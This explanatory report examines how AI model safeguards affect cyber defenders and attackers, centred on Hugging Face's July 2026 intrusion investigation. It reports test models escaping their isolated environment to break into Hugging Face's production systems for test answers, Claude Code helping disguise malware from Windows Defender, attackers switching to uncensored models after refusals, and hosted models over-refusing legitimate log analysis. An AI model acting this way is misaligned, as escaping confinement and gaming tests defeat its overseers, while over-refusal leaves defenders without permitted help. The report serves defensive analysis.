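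Text that is detectable in principle can still go unnoticed. The macOS backdoor contained 38 fake messages, but Apple's rule for it matched only the file's hash, so a slightly altered copy with the same messages would have evaded it.

The other difficulty is false alarms, because many legitimate programs are now built on language models and contain instructions to them. Cloudflare warns against misclassifying such software. An instruction to an AI system should therefore lead to closer inspection, but it isn't enough to classify a program as malware. A request for help with a nuclear weapon is much harder to explain innocently in a script that only downloads and installs another program, so UAC-0099's comment may have made its script easier to detect.

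## What refusals cost defenders and what they deny attackers

The best-documented refusal during a real attack happened at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, when it investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026. Security specialists have since used the case to argue that safeguards hinder defenders but not attackers.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in an isolated environment, without the cyber safeguards it applies to released products, when the models found a way onto the internet. According to OpenAI, they then broke into parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them solve the test.

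Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company turned to AI agents to investigate an intruder it had not yet identified. Hugging Face needed to work out from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events what the intruder had done, which credentials it had reached and which of its actions were decoys. The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of C2 traffic.

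The disclosure, published on 16 July, did not name the models. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published eleven days later, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face wrote in *Anatomy* that the models "refused a large part of that work". The company's earlier description of blocked requests suggests, but doesn't prove, that classifiers were responsible.

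Anthropic counts log analysis and incident response as benign, so by its own definition these blocks were probably false positives. They are also more frequent than earlier tests suggest. Claude Fable 5 rarely refused when Kassianik and colleagues had it investigate attacks, but that work was mostly searching logs, whereas Hugging Face's agents had to read the attack code itself.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the intruder had split its traffic into pieces, compressed them and scrambled them with a key. The team used GLM-5.2 to decode this traffic and the programs hidden in it, and to build an interface for examining the record. This decoding is deobfuscation, much like what an analyst does with a malware sample.

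A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords, keys and other secrets that the team recovered after reproducing the intruder's key and decoding the traffic. A company that gave up after the refusal might never have learned about the rest, although Hugging Face also began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution.

Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the refusals. It says the AI analysis took hours, where such work would usually take days. On Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. By then it had tried the commercial models, switched to GLM-5.2 and reconstructed the timeline, so the refusals can have accounted for only part of those few days. If they came after the team cut off the intruder's network access on 13 July, they delayed the investigation but not the containment.

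Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, which also keeps stolen credentials from leaving that infrastructure. It said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and sent its feedback to the providers. Its business depends on open-weight models, so it had a commercial reason to recommend them and little reason to defend safeguards on hosted ones.

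These refusals would have denied an attacker very little. The attacker who produced a log already knows what is in it. A different criminal might learn something from the decoded version, but would have to find it among about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

### The "safety penalty"

In August 2026, Cisco Talos built a general argument on this case, in an essay that Antipov attributes to David Bianco. The essay calls the friction that defenders meet when safeguards block legitimate work the "safety penalty". The argument has five premises:

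- Most security teams can't afford to build or run a leading model, so they depend on a handful of cloud providers.
- The providers' safeguards block some legitimate security work, and they are getting stricter as the models get better at hacking.
- Every refusal sends the analyst back to doing the work by hand, and a team can't spare that time during an attack.
- Attackers avoid the penalty, because they can pick an open-weight model with fewer restrictions or use one whose safety training someone has removed.
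- Open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders increasingly accept restrictions without getting a better model in return.

Bianco concludes that organisations need "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what their AI may do. Safeguards would remain, but the organisation would set them.

The premise about dependence is plausible, but it is in tension with the premise that open-weight models are catching up. If those models are nearly as good, a team can escape its dependence by running or renting one. The obstacle is then the price of hardware and expertise rather than the provider's policy.

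There is good evidence from Hugging Face and the studies of refusal rates that safeguards block legitimate work. It is less clear that safeguards keep getting stricter, because Anthropic loosened its classifiers with Opus 5 a month before the essay, though mainly for people working on source code.

### Which models attackers use

Talos's own research complicates the claim that attackers avoid the penalty by choosing unrestricted models. In a separate report, Cisco Talos analysed prompt logs that malicious users had accidentally left exposed on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) summarises Talos's finding that hackers of all skill levels were working mostly with closed commercial models. One actor switched from a model that refused to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Most had no need to switch,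 because the hosted models complied without any sophisticated trickery.

The logs are a skewed sample because they come from people who made mistakes and used programs that leave such records. A careful group running its own model on a private server would probably not appear in them. The logs are evidence that many attackers use hosted models, but they can't be used to estimate what share of attackers do.

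This finding supports Bianco's view that safeguards barely slow attackers down, but for a different reason from the one in the essay. It also gives providers a reason to improve their safeguards. If criminals keep using hosted models when they could download others for free, the hosted models presumably give better results or are easier to use, and effective safeguards would deny criminals that advantage. Some criminals may also prefer hosted models because they can use stolen accounts, since some of the actors seemed to be using other companies' accounts and API credentials instead of paying.

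Unrestricted models are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. This count doesn't show how many of the models are any good at hacking or how many criminals use them. The intrusion at Hugging Face isn't evidence of criminals' habits either, because OpenAI had switched off its own safeguards for a test.

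Some commentators expect attackers to move to private models anyway. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence partners as an admission that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds the criminal economy back, and that private AI agents could transform it by helping with several. If attackers do move, providers will no longer be able to refuse their requests, ban them, or study their prompts for evidence about them.

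### How far behind open-weight models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, and its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier.

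A model four months behind can still be very useful. Opus 4.6, used as an assistant, cut weeks of expert work on the fast16 sabotage malware to hours. GLM-5.2 might offer comparable help, although similar results on cyber tests don't guarantee similar skill at reverse engineering.

The gap was wider on the hardest work. In SentinelLABS's full fast16 benchmark, GLM-5.2 made much less progress than GPT-5.6 Sol, though GLM-5.2 had only one run on a small budget. Bianco's claim that defenders no longer get a better model in return for the restrictions therefore depends on the task. An open-weight model was good enough to decode Hugging Face's logs, but an analyst facing something like fast16 would lose a lot of capability by using one.

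Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the downloadable weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Stokel-Walker relays Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request when its safety restrictions were removed.

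When a hosted model refuses a request, an attacker can switch to an open-weight model, but has to accept the difference in quality and the trouble of running it. A defender who has a private model ready is in the same position. The imbalance that Bianco describes is therefore mostly between attackers who have prepared an alternative and defenders who haven't.

### How much time a refusal costs

Bianco writes that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response but doesn't say by how much, and no study has measured the delay across many incidents. A simple example shows what it depends on. Suppose a job takes 45 minutes with a hosted agent, 90 minutes with a slower fallback model that the team has ready, and 8 hours by hand. If safeguards block one job in five at the start, the average times are:

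- With the fallback model: 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 90 = 54 minutes
- By hand: 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 480 = 132 minutes

Refusals add 9 minutes to the average job for a team with a fallback and 87 minutes for a team without one. If the provider halved its refusal rate, the team without a fallback would still lose about 44 minutes per job. Under these assumptions, preparing a fallback saves more time than halving the refusal rate. Even without a fallback, a team using the agent is much faster than one that does everything by hand.

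The 45-minute figure is the upper end of Ballmer's estimate for a live sample, and the other figures are invented. Averages are also of little use during a single attack, when the unprepared team loses either no time or more than seven hours. The delay grows if nobody notices the refusal, or if the team has to choose, download and set up a model while the attack continues. Hugging Face could do this quickly because it works with such models every day.

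Bianco recommends that security teams start by measuring their own refusal rate. The rate would be more useful if teams also recorded which step the safeguard blocked, how long it took someone to notice, and how long it took to get an equally good answer another way. A team might find that ten refusals during routine triage delay its work less than one refusal to decode a payload.

### Criminals who used coding agents

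The case for safeguards rests on what people have done with coding agents when safeguards failed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an early example, in which one criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort money from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000.

Some of that work clearly improved malware. Claude Code produced disguised versions of a tool that carries hidden traffic through a network, so that Windows Defender would not recognise them. When the first attempts failed, it supplied more techniques. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. The same report describes people with few technical skills using AI to develop ransomware, which Anthropic says would once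 have required years of training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations. Google has found that state-backed attackers increasingly misuse Gemini for coding and that some attackers have started to build AI agents that support malware development. But in a report on late 2025, Google said it had not yet seen such groups gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

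Logs that Cisco Talos recovered show how refusals affect an attacker. In one case, someone with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for flooding targets with traffic. The model began to object only after it had delivered the basic tool, as it became apparent that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Its continued objections made the tool harder to maintain, and the user had to put constant effort into getting faults fixed.

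Another actor, whom Talos judges to be a novice-to-intermediate developer, used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into a system for stealing credentials. The system scanned 9,180 machines on the internet and took credentials and source code from 54 systems. Talos recovered none of the actor's conversations with AI, so it is unknown whether a model refused any part of the work.

Talos found that skilled attackers gained the most from AI, while novices got working tools that they could hardly improve. This weakens the case for refusals somewhat, because skilled attackers are also best able to run a private model. Refusals probably most hinder people who need help at every step and wouldn't know how to replace the model. Such people can still do a great deal of harm, as the 54 systems show.

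The Hugging Face intrusion also provides some evidence in favour of safeguards. The models that broke in lacked the protections OpenAI puts on its products, so the incident shows what capable models can do without them. OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. But OpenAI is judging its own product after the event, and detecting an attack doesn't necessarily stop it.

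None of these cases shows how often refusals succeed. They came to light because somebody got a model to help, or at least kept trying. An attacker who gives up after a refusal leaves no malware to find, and one who switches to another model may look like any other attacker. To measure the effect, providers would have to follow a sample of blocked malicious users and find out how many gave up, how many finished elsewhere, and how much worse the result was.

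### Twelve samples out of 405

Unit 42, the research group of security vendor Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples to try to measure how much AI-linked malware reaches real victims. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that only 12 of them, or 3%, appeared on customers' protected machines. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files organisations had used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached.

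The records from customers' machines run from December 2024 to June 2025, so the number is older than the report's date suggests. They end before Anthropic published its case of extortion with Claude Code, and they cannot include any sample that first appeared after June 2025. They also cover only one company's customers, and malware that nobody recognised as AI-linked would not have been among the 405.

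Not all 12 samples were written by AI, either. Seven were versions of the FunkSec ransomware, which several research teams believe its developer partly generated with a language model. The developer compiled all seven within six days, which Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance. The most widespread sample was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 cites it as an example of criminals exploiting the popularity of AI, and coding agents could not prevent that by refusing requests.

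Unit 42 counted malware that reached customers, not requests that models refused. The low number could mean that refusals kept criminals from making good malware, that criminals had little need for AI, or that the collection contained many harmless demonstrations. It does suggest that AI-linked malware was doing limited damage to these customers in early 2025, which limits how much harm refusals could have prevented among them at the time. It is weak evidence about late 2026, when the models are far more capable.

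Palo Alto Networks reports that its products blocked every sample aimed at a customer, using the same methods that catch conventional malware. If that holds more widely, refusals are one barrier among several, and a provider that mistakenly helps an attacker hasn't necessarily caused a successful attack. However, the company has a commercial interest in this claim, and criminals also use AI against these other barriers, as when Claude Code worked on evading Windows Defender.

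### Comparing the fallbacks

A security team can prepare for refusals in several ways, which it can also combine:

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified access | Fewer blocks on strong hosted models | Identity checks, waiting and usually data retention | The provider may reject the team or still block its work |
| Tested model on the team's own machines | No provider can block it, and data stay inside | Hardware, skilled staff and repeated testing | It may be too weak for the hardest samples |
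| Routing by stage of work | A strong model for some steps and a private one for the rest | Two systems to maintain | Context can get lost between models |
| Manual analysis | It needs no model at all | Analysts' time | It is too slow for very large logs |

Verified access is the easiest option to set up, but a team needs to have it before an attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme for defenders only after the incident. Even without an emergency, some people find the requirements excessive. techtipsy, the engineer whose one-line security fix Claude Code interrupted, objects to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up exemptions from data retention for permission to protect their own product, even though criminals don't have to apply.

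Approval also leaves the provider in control. Rob T. Lee writes for the security training organisation SANS that "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the Hugging Face incident, which the company's responders reviewed, and admits he is biased in favour of its advice. A second hosted provider would be a cheaper backup than new hardware, but it would not help if both providers blocked the same request.

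Running a private model solves that problem but takes considerable time, expertise and hardware. According to Cisco Talos, it can take months to obtain the graphics processors, and most security teams have nobody who knows how to run a large model on them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. If each is compressed to four bits, the parameters alone need 320 billion × 0.5 bytes = 160 GB of memory, far more than the graphics card in an ordinary workstation has. Hugging Face used a version of GLM-5.2 compressed in a similar way.

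Teams can instead rent the hardware and install a model of their choice. Talos warns that dedicated capacity is often scarce, and that shared capacity may bring back the provider's filters and the same worries about confidential data. It also suggests that an industry could pay for a shared model. The members would have to agree on rules for using it, and they would all need it at once during an attack on the whole industry.

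The testing Lee advises matters as much as the hardware. A team could give the model past cases with known answers, such as a packed sample and the log of an old intrusion, and record its mistakes, speed and any refusals. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the harness. It also needs to isolate the model's tools from the rest of its network, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security was mixed.

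With routing by stage, the team decides in advance which model does which part of the job. A private model could unpack the sample, decode its traffic and annotate its code. A stronger hosted model could then help draft detection rules and a report from findings that contain no victim data. This keeps the most sensitive material in-house and reduces the load on the private machines. But the hosted model can't check a conclusion against code it hasn't seen, so an early mistake by the weaker model may reach the report unnoticed.

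Talos describes a variant in which a gateway detects refusals and automatically sends those requests to a private model. This costs less to run because the private model handles only the refused requests. However, the gateway acts only on refusals it detects, so it would miss a degraded answer. The two models may also interpret the same request differently. Some refusals are correct, so the team should log every rerouted request and set its own limits, such as allowing the private model to analyse a sample but not to make it harder to detect.

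Manual analysis is still practical for a single sample, and people have to verify an agent's findings anyway, but it is too slow for an intruder that works at machine speed. If an analyst spent one minute on each of the intruder's 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, the review would take about 293 hours, or more than seven 40-hour weeks. The company grouped related actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would still take more than 100 hours at one minute each.

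Sometimes a team can skip the analysis. The intruder had scattered benchmark code around Hugging Face's systems, and responders could not tell it from real rootkits. According to SANS, the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies rather than work out which files were dangerous.
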